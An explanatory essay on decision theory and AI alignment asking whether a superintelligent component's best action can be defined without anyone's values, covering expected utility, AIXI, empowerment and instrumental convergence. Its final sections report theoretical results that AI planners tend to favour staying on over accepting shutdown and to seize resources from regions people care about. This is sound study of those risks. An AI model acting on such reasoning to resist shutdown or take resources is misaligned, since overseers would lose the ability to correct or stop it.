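# Can the best action for a superintelligence be defined without the values of the agent it belongs to?

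## What makes an action optimal, and how can one agent be part of another?

An action is optimal when no other action open to the agent does better by some standard. Decision theory usually takes that standard from the agent. For example, the best way to get to work depends on whether the commuter would rather save time or money. Which standard to use is less clear when the agent that chooses is part of a larger agent. A purchasing department picks suppliers for a firm, and most people would judge its choices by what the firm wants, even if the department prefers something else.

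Suppose the part is a superintelligence, roughly an AI system that reasons far better than any person or group of people. Does it make sense to say that such a system could work out the best thing to do without considering anyone's wishes? This is partly a question for decision theory and partly one for AI alignment, the research field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend. Economists who study teams have worked on a version of the problem, since team members choose separately while sharing a goal. So have philosophers of practical reason, who ask whether people can use reason to decide what to want or only how to get it.

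### Expected utility

A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. A *prior* is the probabilities an agent gives to possible worlds before it updates on any evidence. A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does in every situation it may meet. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, describes a policy as a table, possibly infinite, that lists an action for every history of observations the agent could have.

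To get the *expected utility* of an action, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and add up the results. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility*, lightly adapted:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P_a(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $P_a(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent takes action $a$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of $o$. The optimal action is the available action with the highest total:

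$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} \sum_{o} P_a(o)\,U(o)$$

where $A$ is the set of options. Several actions can tie for first place, in which case any of them will do. The same formula ranks whole policies if one puts a policy in the place of $a$.

Suppose a seriously ill person has a superintelligent planner, an AI system that forecasts what each of two treatments would do for her and chooses between them.

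| | Probability | Years of life | Of which independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, if it goes well | 0.5 | 20 | 6 |
| A, if it goes badly | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 8 | 7 |

If utility is years of life, A scores 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 4 = 12 and B scores 8, so A is optimal. If utility is years of independent life, A scores 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4 and B scores 7, so B is optimal. The two calculations use the same forecasts from the planner and differ only in $U$.

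Most people presumably care about both independent years and total years. If independent years have a weight of $w$ and total years a weight of $1 - w$, A scores $12 - 8w$ and B scores $8 - w$, so A scores higher until $w$ reaches 4/7, or about 0.57. The weight is a fact about the patient, so the planner could know everything about the two treatments without knowing it.

Real people differ on this. *What matters most to older adults in treatment decision making* (Hanewinkel, van der Wal-Huisman and colleagues, 2025) asked 333 Dutch people aged 50 and over to choose between pairs of imaginary treatments for a life-threatening illness. Most put independence ahead of life expectancy, while a little under a quarter did the reverse. They were volunteers at a fair, nearly all living independently, and people who are ill may choose differently. *Health outcome priorities of people with multiple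 long-term conditions* (Sathanapally, Chudasama and colleagues, 2024) surveyed patients in England and found the opposite order. Of the 884 who gave a strict ranking, 44% put staying alive first and 33% put independence first. Another 1,570 tied some of their scores or left one out. Some of them may have been in a hurry, but it also seems likely that many people have no exact ranking to report.

Even an exact ranking would not be enough, because the distances between outcomes matter as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows this with an umbrella and a 60% chance of rain. Being dry and unburdened is best, being dry with an umbrella to carry comes next, and getting wet is worst. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella beats leaving it by 5 to 4. With utilities of 8, 4 and 2 the order of the outcomes is just as before, but now leaving the umbrella wins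 by 4.4 to 4. (Some changes to the numbers are harmless. Counting the patient's life in months instead of years multiplies every score by 12 and leaves the better treatment where it was.)

An optimal action can still turn out badly. *Intelligent Agents* describes a man who crosses an empty street to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door that fell off an airliner, though he did nothing irrational. Likewise, a patient who judges outcomes by years of life, chooses A and lives only four more years has still made the optimal choice given the evidence she and the planner had.

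### What intelligence adds

The definition needs four inputs:

- the options, meaning the actions the agent can take
- the agent's beliefs, which start from its prior and change with evidence
- the utility function
- the decision rule, which turns beliefs and utilities into a ranking of the options

The fourth is a substantive choice, though it is easy to overlook because "maximise expected utility" sounds like part of the meaning of "optimal". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022) separates the utility function and the probabilities from the norm that combines them, and describes several challenges to that norm, including one from risk aversion. For example, a very cautious patient might rank treatments by their worst outcome. She would then choose B even if she cared only about years of life, because its worst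 outcome is 8 years rather than 4.

Which of the inputs improve with intelligence depends on what "intelligence" means. A usable definition, from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. On that definition, beliefs improve most obviously. Options improve too, in the sense that a better planner notices treatments that a worse one would miss, or invents a new one.

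The gain from better beliefs also depends on the utility function. Suppose the planner improves until it can predict whether A will go well for this patient. If she counts years of life, the best policy is to take A when it will go well and B when it won't. That policy averages 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 8 = 14 years, two more than A alone. If she counts independent years, the prediction is worth nothing to her, because A gives 6 at best and B gives 7, so she should take B whatever the planner predicts.

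The decision rule is a less clear case. A superintelligence would apply any given rule with fewer mistakes, and it might produce better arguments about which rule to use. But Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, shows that forecasting skill doesn't settle which rule to use. A predictor who is right 90% of the time lets an agent take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. She has already put $1 million in the closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence about what she predicted, so taking one box has an expected value of $900,000 and taking both has an expected value of $101,000. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice can cause, and the choice can't change what is in the closed box, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more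 either way. Two agents could therefore agree on the options, the value of money and the predictor's record, and still choose differently.

Skill at prediction can help a planner find out what its patient wants, but this improves the planner's beliefs about her utility function without changing the function itself. Bostrom makes this separation explicit in his orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, though not everyone accepts it. Standard decision theory fits the thesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which desires are appropriate and considers only whether an agent's attitudes are coherent.

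The same behaviour can therefore be optimal by one measure and poor by another. A robot vacuum cleaner in *Intelligent Agents* moves back and forth between two squares and sucks up any dirt it finds. If it earns a point for each clean square at each moment, no other policy has a higher expected score. If it also loses a point for every movement, it does badly, because it keeps moving after both squares are clean.

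None of this determines whose utility function belongs in the formula. Most decision theorists now interpret $U$ as a representation of the agent's own preferences, but the philosopher John Broome interprets it as a measure of which outcomes are objectively better, and the mathematics works equally well on his interpretation. This dispute about the nature of value arises even for an agent that stands alone. If the agent is part of another, there are also at least two sets of preferences that could determine $U$.

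### Parts and wholes

Bostrom (1997), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including "general wisdom". If wisdom includes knowing what is worth wanting, then a superintelligence has good values by definition, which partly answers the question without argument. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, instead define it by performance, as a system that outdoes large, well-coordinated groups of human experts at virtually all tasks. They illustrate the scale with tens of thousands of experts working on one problem for ten years. This definition is more useful here because it describes what a system can do and leaves open what the system is for.

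The *whole* is the larger agent to which another agent belongs. A *component* is a part that chooses actions itself, within a whole. In most cases that matter here, it is the superintelligent part. The *individual* is a person who belongs to a whole along with a more capable system.

Agents are often part of larger agents. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit gives the examples of corporations with their departments and states with their citizens, and thinks a single human mind with conflicting desires can be described the same way. But not every collection of agents is itself an agent, and ten strangers in a lift are not. Kulveit treats a collection as an agent if it helps to model it as having beliefs and goals, and he complained that nobody had a good mathematics for this. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) have since offered one in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They count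 a group as a single agent when an observer can successfully predict its behaviour by treating its joint actions as rational and directed at a goal.

One of their examples shows how much a part's aim can differ from the aim of the whole. In an actor-critic system, a common design in machine learning, the "actor" picks actions that the "critic" will score highly, while the critic adjusts its scores to match the reward received. Neither part maximises the reward, but together they behave like an agent that does.

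By this test, the patient and her planner make up a whole if she follows most of its advice and it adjusts when she refuses, because an observer could then probably predict the pair fairly well as one agent with one set of aims. If she ignores its advice, they are two separate agents.

An agent can be less intelligent than another agent that is part of it. Bostrom does not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligent, because they are not intellects and do worse than a single brain at many things, such as holding a conversation. By the same reasoning, a company with a superintelligence in its planning office might remain fairly unintelligent if its board met once a month and rejected every plan it couldn't understand.

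AI agents already work in teams. Genewein and colleagues mention a system in which several agents run tournaments between hypotheses to find new uses for existing drugs. They also expect that a single superintelligence might consist of millions of instances acting in parallel, so one agent could be part of another within the AI system as well as between the system and people. A person joined to a superintelligence, like the patient with her planner, is still hypothetical. Today's AI is superhuman at many tasks but not at virtually all of them, and *From Slaves to Synths* (2026), a study of legal personality, describes superintelligence itself as hypothetical.

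### Two readings of the question

On one reading, a superintelligent component is part of a less capable whole. Consider a patient with a superintelligent planner. The planner thinks about treatments, but the patient runs her own life, so what they can achieve together depends on what she will agree to and turn up for. The question is then whether the planner should maximise her utility function, its own, or something that belongs to neither of them.

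On the other reading, an individual sits inside a more capable system. Suppose the planner also manages her money, her home and her appointments, and her own judgement has become one small input to a system that would work much the same without it. She prefers B, but the system as a whole ranks A higher. It is then unclear what claim her preference still has, and on what grounds anyone could say that A is the best action "for" the system when she is part of it. An answer for the superintelligent component does not automatically apply to the included individual. For example, a person could hold that a planner must serve the patient who employs it and still be unsure how much one member's wishes should count in a system that also serves other people.

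Another ambiguity causes more confusion. "Without the values of the whole" can mean that the whole's values play no part in *defining* the best action, or that the component *works out* the best action without consulting the whole, and either can be true without the other.

Suppose the planner has read thirty years of the patient's letters and knows that she dreads a nursing home more than death. It picks B without asking her. B is still the best action only because of what she values, and if the letters had shown the opposite, the planner should have picked A. Now suppose a different planner asks her every morning about her pain, her appetite and her other medicines, and uses her answers to forecast how long she will live. It ranks the treatments by years of life, a standard that doesn't depend on her values. Its builders copied that measure from clinical guidelines, which, as Hanewinkel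 and colleagues note, often use survival or life expectancy as the main outcome.

A superintelligence would presumably be very good at choosing for the agent it belongs to without consulting it. People who know each other well do this every day. When a husband correctly orders for his wife without asking, the dish is best by her tastes rather than objectively. To define the best action independently of the larger agent's values, the superintelligence would need a standard that stayed the same however those values changed, and a reason for calling an action that meets it the best one.

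## Can optimality be defined without any values?

If a formula could determine the best action using only facts about the world and the available options, a superintelligent planner could apply it to any patient without needing anyone's values. Several formulas look like they might do this.

### Every policy is optimal for something

One way to avoid choosing a utility function is to call a policy optimal if at least one utility function ranks it first. Unfortunately, every policy passes this test. Take any policy $\pi$ that names one action for each situation, let $h$ be the complete history of what the agent observes and does, and define

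$$U_\pi(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one } \pi \text{ prescribes} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An agent that follows $\pi$ is certain to get a utility of 1, which is the maximum, so $\pi$ is optimal. Any policy that departs from $\pi$ in a situation that might arise gets less. A planner that recommends whichever treatment comes first in the alphabet is therefore optimal for a utility function that rewards alphabetical recommendations, and a stone is optimal for one that rewards lying still.

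$U_\pi$ seems like a cheat because it scores the agent's own choices and ignores what happens to the patient. Suppose instead that utility may depend only on her years of life and her years of independence. A planner that recommends A on even dates and B on odd ones is then optimal only if she is exactly indifferent between the treatments, as she is at a weight of 4/7. This restriction excludes many policies, but it does so because someone decided that years of life matter and dates don't. If the description of an outcome may include the date of treatment, the even-and-odd planner is again optimal for some utility function.

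Optimality is still useful despite this argument, since "optimal for years of life" rules out treatment B. The argument does make it hard to infer an agent's utility function from its behaviour. Extra intelligence doesn't help, because the stone already has a perfect score.

### Universal intelligence and AIXI

A more promising idea is to score an agent on every goal at once. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

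$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, described by its policy.
- $\mu$ is an environment, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history.
- $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that $\pi$ can expect in $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\mu$, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a chosen universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.
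- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined in 2000. AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in, so it averages over all of them. In the notation of Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*:

$$\xi = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \nu \qquad\qquad a_t = \arg\max_{a} Q^*_{\xi}(h_{<t}, a)$$

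Each $\nu$ is a candidate environment with a prior weight $w_\nu$, usually $2^{-K(\nu)}$, and $\xi$ is their weighted mixture. The history before step $t$ is $h_{<t}$, and $Q^*_\xi$ is AIXI's expected future reward from taking action $a$ now and acting as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. AIXI is a theoretical ideal that no computer can run exactly, because no program can compute $K$.

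Neither formula includes a particular goal, but both include rewards that come from outside the agent. Legg and Hutter describe reward as a signal of how good the agent's situation is, and they leave open what causes it. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and earns a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the player instead earns the dollar for a wrong guess, the coins behave as before, but the best policy is to always guess zero (or two), which wins 75% of the time.

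| | Pays for right guesses | Pays for wrong guesses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess one head | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Always guess zero heads | $0.25 | $0.75 | $0.50 |

The two policies tie on average, and the result extends beyond the coin example. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and pair each environment with a reversed version that gives $1 - r$ wherever the original gives $r$. If both have the same weight, an agent that ignores its reward signal gets the same average reward whatever it does. An agent can do better only by using the signal to work out which version it is in. So $\Upsilon$ measures how well an agent can serve whatever goal it is given.

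The average also favors some goals over others. Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI's prior covers reward functions as well as environments, and that simpler ones get exponentially more weight. If one reward function takes 20 more bits to describe than another, it starts with about a millionth of the other's weight. One woman's dread of nursing homes is presumably harder to describe than years of life, so a reward function that includes it would start with less weight.

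In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) make the agent's values an explicit input by allowing any continuous utility function over histories in place of reward. They do this partly because a utility function that users can specify might help with alignment. They prove that a best policy exists for each such function, but the proof gives no reason to prefer one function to another.

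In their version, the best policy also depends on the value given to the end of the agent's existence. In one of their examples, an agent can earn 1 at every step safely, or 2 at every step with a 50% risk each time that its existence ends. Each step counts half as much as the one before. If the end is worth zero, the safe policy scores 1 and the risky one scores 2/3. If 3 is subtracted from every reward and the end is still worth zero, the safe policy scores −2 and the risky one −1/3, so the agent should take the risk. If the agent's existence could never end, the subtraction would not change which policy is better.

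### Leike and Hutter's negative results

Hutter's survey *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) described AIXI as "completely and essentially uniquely defined". Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) undermined the main results that had supported calling AIXI optimal.

One of those results concerned Pareto optimality. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The criterion is attractive here because it needs no weights. AIXI meets it, but so does every other policy. If a rival seems to beat $\pi$, there must be some history after which the two policies choose different actions. Some computable environment produces exactly that history, then gives the maximum reward forever if the agent does what $\pi$ would do next, and gives none otherwise. The rival does worse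 than $\pi$ there, so it doesn't beat $\pi$. Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments". Each is built to favour a particular policy, much as the utility function that rewards a stone for lying still is built to favour the stone.

The score $\Upsilon$ weighs environments against each other, so it can rank policies, but its weights depend on which universal Turing machine measures the length of programs. Legg and Hutter knew in 2007 that changing the machine could change the ranking, and expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents. But Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable policy, including one that does nothing, some universal machine gives it almost the highest possible score. They also proved that an AIXI agent whose prior comes from a badly chosen machine can score almost the minimum when an ordinary machine sets the weights.

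They prove this with a "dogmatic prior". Suppose AIXI assigns probability 10/11 to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows some policy $\pi$, but gives no reward ever again once it deviates, and 1/11 to the ordinary mixture. With rewards scaled so that the best possible future is worth 1, deviating is worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09. So AIXI follows $\pi$ for as long as it expects more than 0.1 in reward from doing so. It never finds out that it was wrong, because the two hypotheses look identical to an agent that never deviates. In a task that rewards correctly predicted bits, AIXI could get stuck on a policy that is right a third of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin.

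A system that only makes predictions can recover from a bad choice of machine after a limited number of extra errors, because it receives the right answer whatever it predicted, whereas an agent observes only the consequences of what it did.

Leike and Hutter accept that such machines are unnatural, but ruling them out for that reason would require a satisfactory definition of a natural machine, and nobody has one. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to find the machines that other machines can simulate with the fewest extra bits, but the distribution he needed does not exist. It would also be hard to exclude bad machines by requiring that they can simulate a good one with few extra bits, because the bad machine in the example above needs at most four to run the good machine's programs.

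A bad prior is not quite a hidden preference, because a prior is a belief. But environments in this framework include their rewards, so whoever picks the machine also decides which goals the agent initially expects to face.

### Later criticism and repairs

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) reject the simplicity weighting altogether. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, they write that they know of no serious foundation for the belief that simple environments are more likely than complex ones. Without probabilities, an agent can still discard *dominated* actions. An action is dominated if some other action does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Several actions usually remain, and Dominitz and Manski argue that no way of choosing among them is uniquely optimal.

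The two treatments show the difficulty even if the patient cares only about years of life. Neither dominates the other, because A gives 20 years if it goes well and 4 if it doesn't, while B always gives 8. *Maximin*, the very cautious patient's rule, picks B. *Minimax regret* picks the treatment with the smallest possible shortfall from the best choice in hindsight. This is A, which could fall short by at most 4 years, while B could fall short by 12. Both rules and the test for dominance need a measure of welfare, which Dominitz and Manski treat as an expression of the decision-maker's personal preferences.

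Other researchers have fixed the part of the problem that comes from the prior. AIXI goes wrong mainly because it explores too little. Leike and Hutter point to BayesExp, an agent by Tor Lattimore that explores more. On average over time, its performance approaches the best possible in any computable environment, whichever machine it uses. However, it sometimes explores by taking actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous.

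Kim and Lee have since proved a stronger guarantee for an agent called AIQI, which predicts its own future reward directly and acts at random a small fraction of the time. Its designer can choose any margin of error, and in the long run AIQI will almost surely stay within that margin of the best achievable value. The proof assumes that AIQI's hypotheses include the true pattern of rewards under its own behaviour. No deterministic agent, including AIXI, can guarantee this for margins below 1/4.

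These guarantees apply only in the limit of an endless series of actions. They also compare the agent with the best that is still possible after its past actions, so they are of little use to a patient who chooses a treatment once. They don't establish where reward comes from either, because the theory takes as given the number between 0 and 1 that AIQI receives at each step.

### Bounded optimality

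AIXI has unlimited time to think, and real machines don't. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, give the example of a chess program that always finds the right move but may take $10^{50}$ times too long. They propose to judge programs instead of single actions. A *bounded-optimal* agent runs the best program that its machine can run:

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

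Here $M$ is the machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs it can run, $\mathbf{E}$ is a set of environments with a probability for each, and $V$ is the expected utility when $M$ runs program $l$.

They apply this to a mail sorter, which has to read an address and choose a bin before the next letter arrives. Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds. With numbers from one of their examples, a procedure that takes seven seconds and gives a utility of 0.7 has a 30% chance of finishing in time, so its expected utility is 0.21. A procedure that takes five seconds and gives 0.5 has a 50% chance, so its expected utility is 0.25, which makes it the better choice even though its answers are worse.

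Bounded optimality improves on perfect rationality because it requires only what the machine can do, but it still depends on a utility function. Russell and Subramanian say this function is external to both the agent and its environment, and defines the problem the designer has to solve. The mail sorter's designer wants accurate sorting, few rejected letters and no jams, so someone has to decide how many rejected letters are as bad as one in the wrong bin. They point out that even a deadline is mainly a constraint on the utility function, because it makes late actions worthless.

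Russell and Subramanian also construct "universal" programs, which are optimal in a weaker, asymptotic sense no matter how the utility of an answer depends on its timing. These programs are universal only with respect to time, and the quality of each answer is still an input.

A bounded-optimal program need not represent the utility function. A mail sorter could be optimal without storing a description of what the post office wants. Similarly, a superintelligent component could act optimally without having values or consulting anyone's, as long as its designer had already set the standard for what counts as optimal. If a hospital designed the patient's planner, that standard might well be the hospital's.

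### Empowerment

Empowerment is probably the closest thing to a standard with no goal in it. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce it by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would say yes even if they had no bottle to open, because it is good to be prepared. Klyubin and colleagues had proposed a way to measure this in 2005:

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S)$$

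$A$ is a sequence of actions, $S$ is what the agent's sensors register afterwards, and $p(a)$ is a probability distribution over action sequences. The *mutual information* $I(A;S)$ is the number of bits someone would learn about $A$ by seeing only $S$. Its maximum over all $p(a)$ is the *channel capacity* from actions to later states, which is the agent's empowerment. If every action sequence has exactly one result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable results the agent can reach. An agent that can reach eight such results has 3 bits of empowerment, and one whose actions all lead to the same result has 0.

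Suppose that, within a month, treatment B would leave a patient able to bring about 64 distinguishable situations and treatment A only 32. Her empowerment is then 6 bits with B and 5 with A, so B ranks higher regardless of what she wants. But the choice of a month needs a justification, because a longer period can reverse the ranking. Over ten years, A ranks higher because she would live for only eight years with B, which makes her empowerment zero, while A gives her an even chance of living for twenty.

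Someone also has to choose settings other than the time horizon. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) adds a convention about resolution, which is how different two states must be to count as distinct. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), a "sensor" determines which parts of the future state the agent seeks to control. A person who thinks visiting a sister matters more than choosing among forty television channels would want a sensor that registers the visits and not the channels.

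Even with all the settings fixed, maximising empowerment means preferring to keep options open. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) supports the measure with a maxim from the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster: "I shall act always so as to increase the total number of choices". Many people don't live like that. A patient might want to enter a convent, or to stop having to make decisions. The measure also counts options she will never use, because what *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) calls *potential empowerment* is the most control she could have.

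Salge and colleagues answer that empowerment is a proxy. Evolution gives organisms too little feedback to prepare them for each situation separately, so a general drive to gain influence could help them survive and reproduce in many situations. This is close to convergent instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, which help with most final goals. They offer it as a hypothesis and don't consider the evidence conclusive. It seems plausible for animals, but it makes fitness the real standard and empowerment a way of estimating it. They also concede that an agent maximising empowerment won't seek a state someone else wants it to reach unless that state also gives the agent high empowerment.

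*A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) offers a bolder defence, treating empowerment as a natural source of value that can justify goals. For example, a key is worth having if an agent can do more with it than without it. This works well for tools such as keys. It is less clear why having more options should be good in itself, since a patient could deny that it is without being wrong about how much control she has.

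An assistant that maximises a person's empowerment can also prefer an interface that is useless for every goal she might have, as Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. For example, one control panel might have three buttons, each of which achieves one of the three things she might want, while another has 1,024 settings for the colour of a lamp. The first gives her about 1.6 bits of empowerment and the second gives her 10, so the assistant would choose the second.

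They compare empowerment with *individual power*, a measure by Heitzig and Potham that brings goals back in:

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

$C_h(s,g)$ is the probability that person $h$, starting from state $s$, would achieve goal $g$ if she pursued it (optionally discounted for delay). The sum runs over a list of possible goals, and nobody needs to know which one she has. The lamp panel now scores as low as it should. But the ranking of options can depend on the exponent $\zeta$. Suppose one treatment would give the patient a 60% chance of achieving whichever of two goals she pursued, and another would make one goal certain and the other impossible. At $\zeta = 1.1$ the first treatment scores higher, by about 1.14 to 1 (before taking logarithms), and at $\zeta = 2$ it scores lower, by 0.72 to 1. Heitzig and Potham's axioms require only that $\zeta$ be greater than 1, so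 they allow both rankings.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) gives axioms for a measure of this kind and offers an alternative version for designers who don't want to choose the list of goals separately. Under one axiom, neutrality, only the pattern of success rates matters, not which goals they belong to. Avoiding a nursing home then counts the same as getting a window seat. This patient would have good reason to object to that, though it may be a fair rule for an assistant that serves many people and knows little about any of them.

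## Are some actions optimal whatever an agent values?

Even if no formula can pick the best action without values, some actions might be best under every set of values, or nearly every one. A superintelligence could take those actions without learning the values of the agent it belongs to.

### Dominance and free information

Judging whether one action dominates another requires no probabilities, but it does require a measure of welfare. Suppose a new version of treatment A gave one more year of life than A, whether it went well or badly. The new version would dominate A for a patient who wants to live longer, but A would dominate the new version for a patient who would rather die sooner.

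The same problem arises for any two one-off actions with different expected consequences. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) proves that infinitely many utility functions favour each action. If the consequences differ, some set of outcomes is more likely after one action than after the other. An agent that assigns a utility of 1 to those outcomes and 0 to all others should choose the first action, while an agent with the reverse utilities should choose the second. For example, a patient who wants only to be alive in ten years should choose A, and one who wants only to be alive in five should choose B.

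No one-off action, then, can beat a rival on every utility function. However, a choice can be at least as good as its rival on every utility function if it leaves the agent free to do whatever the rival would have allowed. The statistician I. J. Good used this idea in 1967 to prove that free information never lowers expected utility:

$$\sum_x P(x)\,\max_a EU(a \mid x)\;\ge\;\max_a EU(a)$$

Here $x$ is a possible result of looking. The left side is the expected utility of looking before choosing, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing now. An agent that looks can always ignore what it finds, so it can't expect to do worse.

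Suppose the hospital offers a free test that reveals whether A will work. Like a perfect forecast from the planner, the test is worth two years to a patient who counts years of life and nothing to one who counts independent years. Neither patient has a reason to refuse it, but if it shows that A will work, the patient who counts years of life should take A and the other should still take B.

Suppose a patient cares about both, with a weight of $w$ on independent years and $1-w$ on total years. The test is worth $2 + w/2$ to her until $w$ reaches 4/7, where she values the two treatments equally and the test is worth about 2.3. Its value then falls to zero at $w = 12/13$. A patient with a higher weight would take B even after a good result, so she should refuse the test if it meant an hour's wait.

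So "free" is a demanding condition. Bostrom points out that the result also assumes knowledge has no value or disvalue in itself, which is false for a patient who would rather not know how long she has to live. It also assumes that other agents can't read the agent's mind. An insurer who could read the patient's mind might raise her premium because of what she had learned.

The agent must also be able to rely on its own later choices. Gallow describes an agent that wants only paperclips and faces a problem similar to Newcomb's. Yesterday an infallible predictor gave it 100 paperclips if she expected it to hand one back today, and none otherwise. If the agent learns her prediction, it will have no reason to hand one back, so she will have predicted that and given it nothing. If it doesn't learn the prediction and follows evidential decision theory, it will hand one back and keep 99. It should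 therefore give up even 90 paperclips to avoid finding out, since it would still have 9 left. An agent that could bind itself in advance to hand one back wouldn't need to give up the 90.

### Convergent instrumental goals

Information is useful for many purposes, and so are money and time. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives" to preserve themselves and gather resources unless someone designed them otherwise. Bostrom developed this into the *instrumental convergence thesis*. Some things raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list has five items:

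- survival
- keeping its present final goals
- greater intelligence
- better technology
- more resources

A planner that has been switched off can't lengthen its patient's life or protect her independence. By either standard, it has a reason to keep running, even if it places no value on its own existence.

Bostrom allows exceptions. Software that can copy itself has less need to protect any one copy. An agent might change its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain, and an agent with good advisers may not need to be clever. The goal of acquiring resources has fewer exceptions than one might expect. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could still use more resources to recheck the count, if it had no better use for them.

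He also avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people have good reason to file a tax return whatever they want from life, but few feel an urge to do it.

### Taking resources from a region

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives a mathematical version of the claim about resources. It divides the universe into regions. Each region's final state gets a score, and the agent's utility is the sum of these scores. The agent's resources determine which actions it can take. An agent is *indifferent* to a region if every state of that region gets the same score. A "cheap lunch" is a plan that gives back whatever it uses and produces something extra, as solar panels eventually generate more energy than went into making them.

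Suppose an agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there would let it do better elsewhere than it could without those resources. Then every optimal strategy extracts resources from that region, because the agent gains elsewhere and loses nothing there. The result also holds if the agent cares a little about the region. If events there could change its utility by at most 3, and the resources would add more than 3 elsewhere, the agent still takes them.

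The paper's example is a universe made of bits. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit, which ruins the bit and yields a unit of energy, or use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose there is a region the agent doesn't care about, and the other regions start with at least as many 0s as that region has bits. The agent then burns all of that region's bits or all but one. If it does care about the region, it turns some of the bits into 1s and burns most of the rest. In both cases, a resident who wanted the 0s left alone would lose nearly all of them.

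Benson-Tilsen and Soares use this to answer the suggestion that a powerful system would leave people alone or trade with them. In their model, the system trades only while trading yields more than taking. They acknowledge that the model is simple. Its agent has unlimited ability to plan, stands outside the universe it acts on, and values each region independently of the others. Extra resources can't hurt this agent because it can leave them unused, just as it can ignore free information, whereas real resources need guarding and provoke rivals.

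### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, ask how many goals favour an action. Suppose the patient's planner can accept a shutdown or stay on, and if it stays on it chooses a treatment:

```
            ┌── accept shutdown ──> off
planner ────┤
            │                  ┌──> treatment A
            └── stay on ───────┤
                               └──> treatment B
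```

Suppose only the endings carry a reward, and assign the rewards 3, 2 and 1 to them in every possible order.

| Off | A | B | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | accept shutdown |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | accept shutdown |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | stay on |

Staying on is optimal in four cases out of six. With nine treatments to choose from, it would be optimal in nine-tenths of them.

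The theorem generalises this. Suppose two actions lead to separate sets of options that the agent can't reach in any other way, and one set contains a copy of the other after the states are relabelled. Then for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller. "Most reward functions" therefore means most ways of reassigning the same rewards to different states, not most of the goals that engineers would try to give a planner or that training would produce. If the builders gave shutdown a reward of 3, the four rows in which the planner stays on would not apply.

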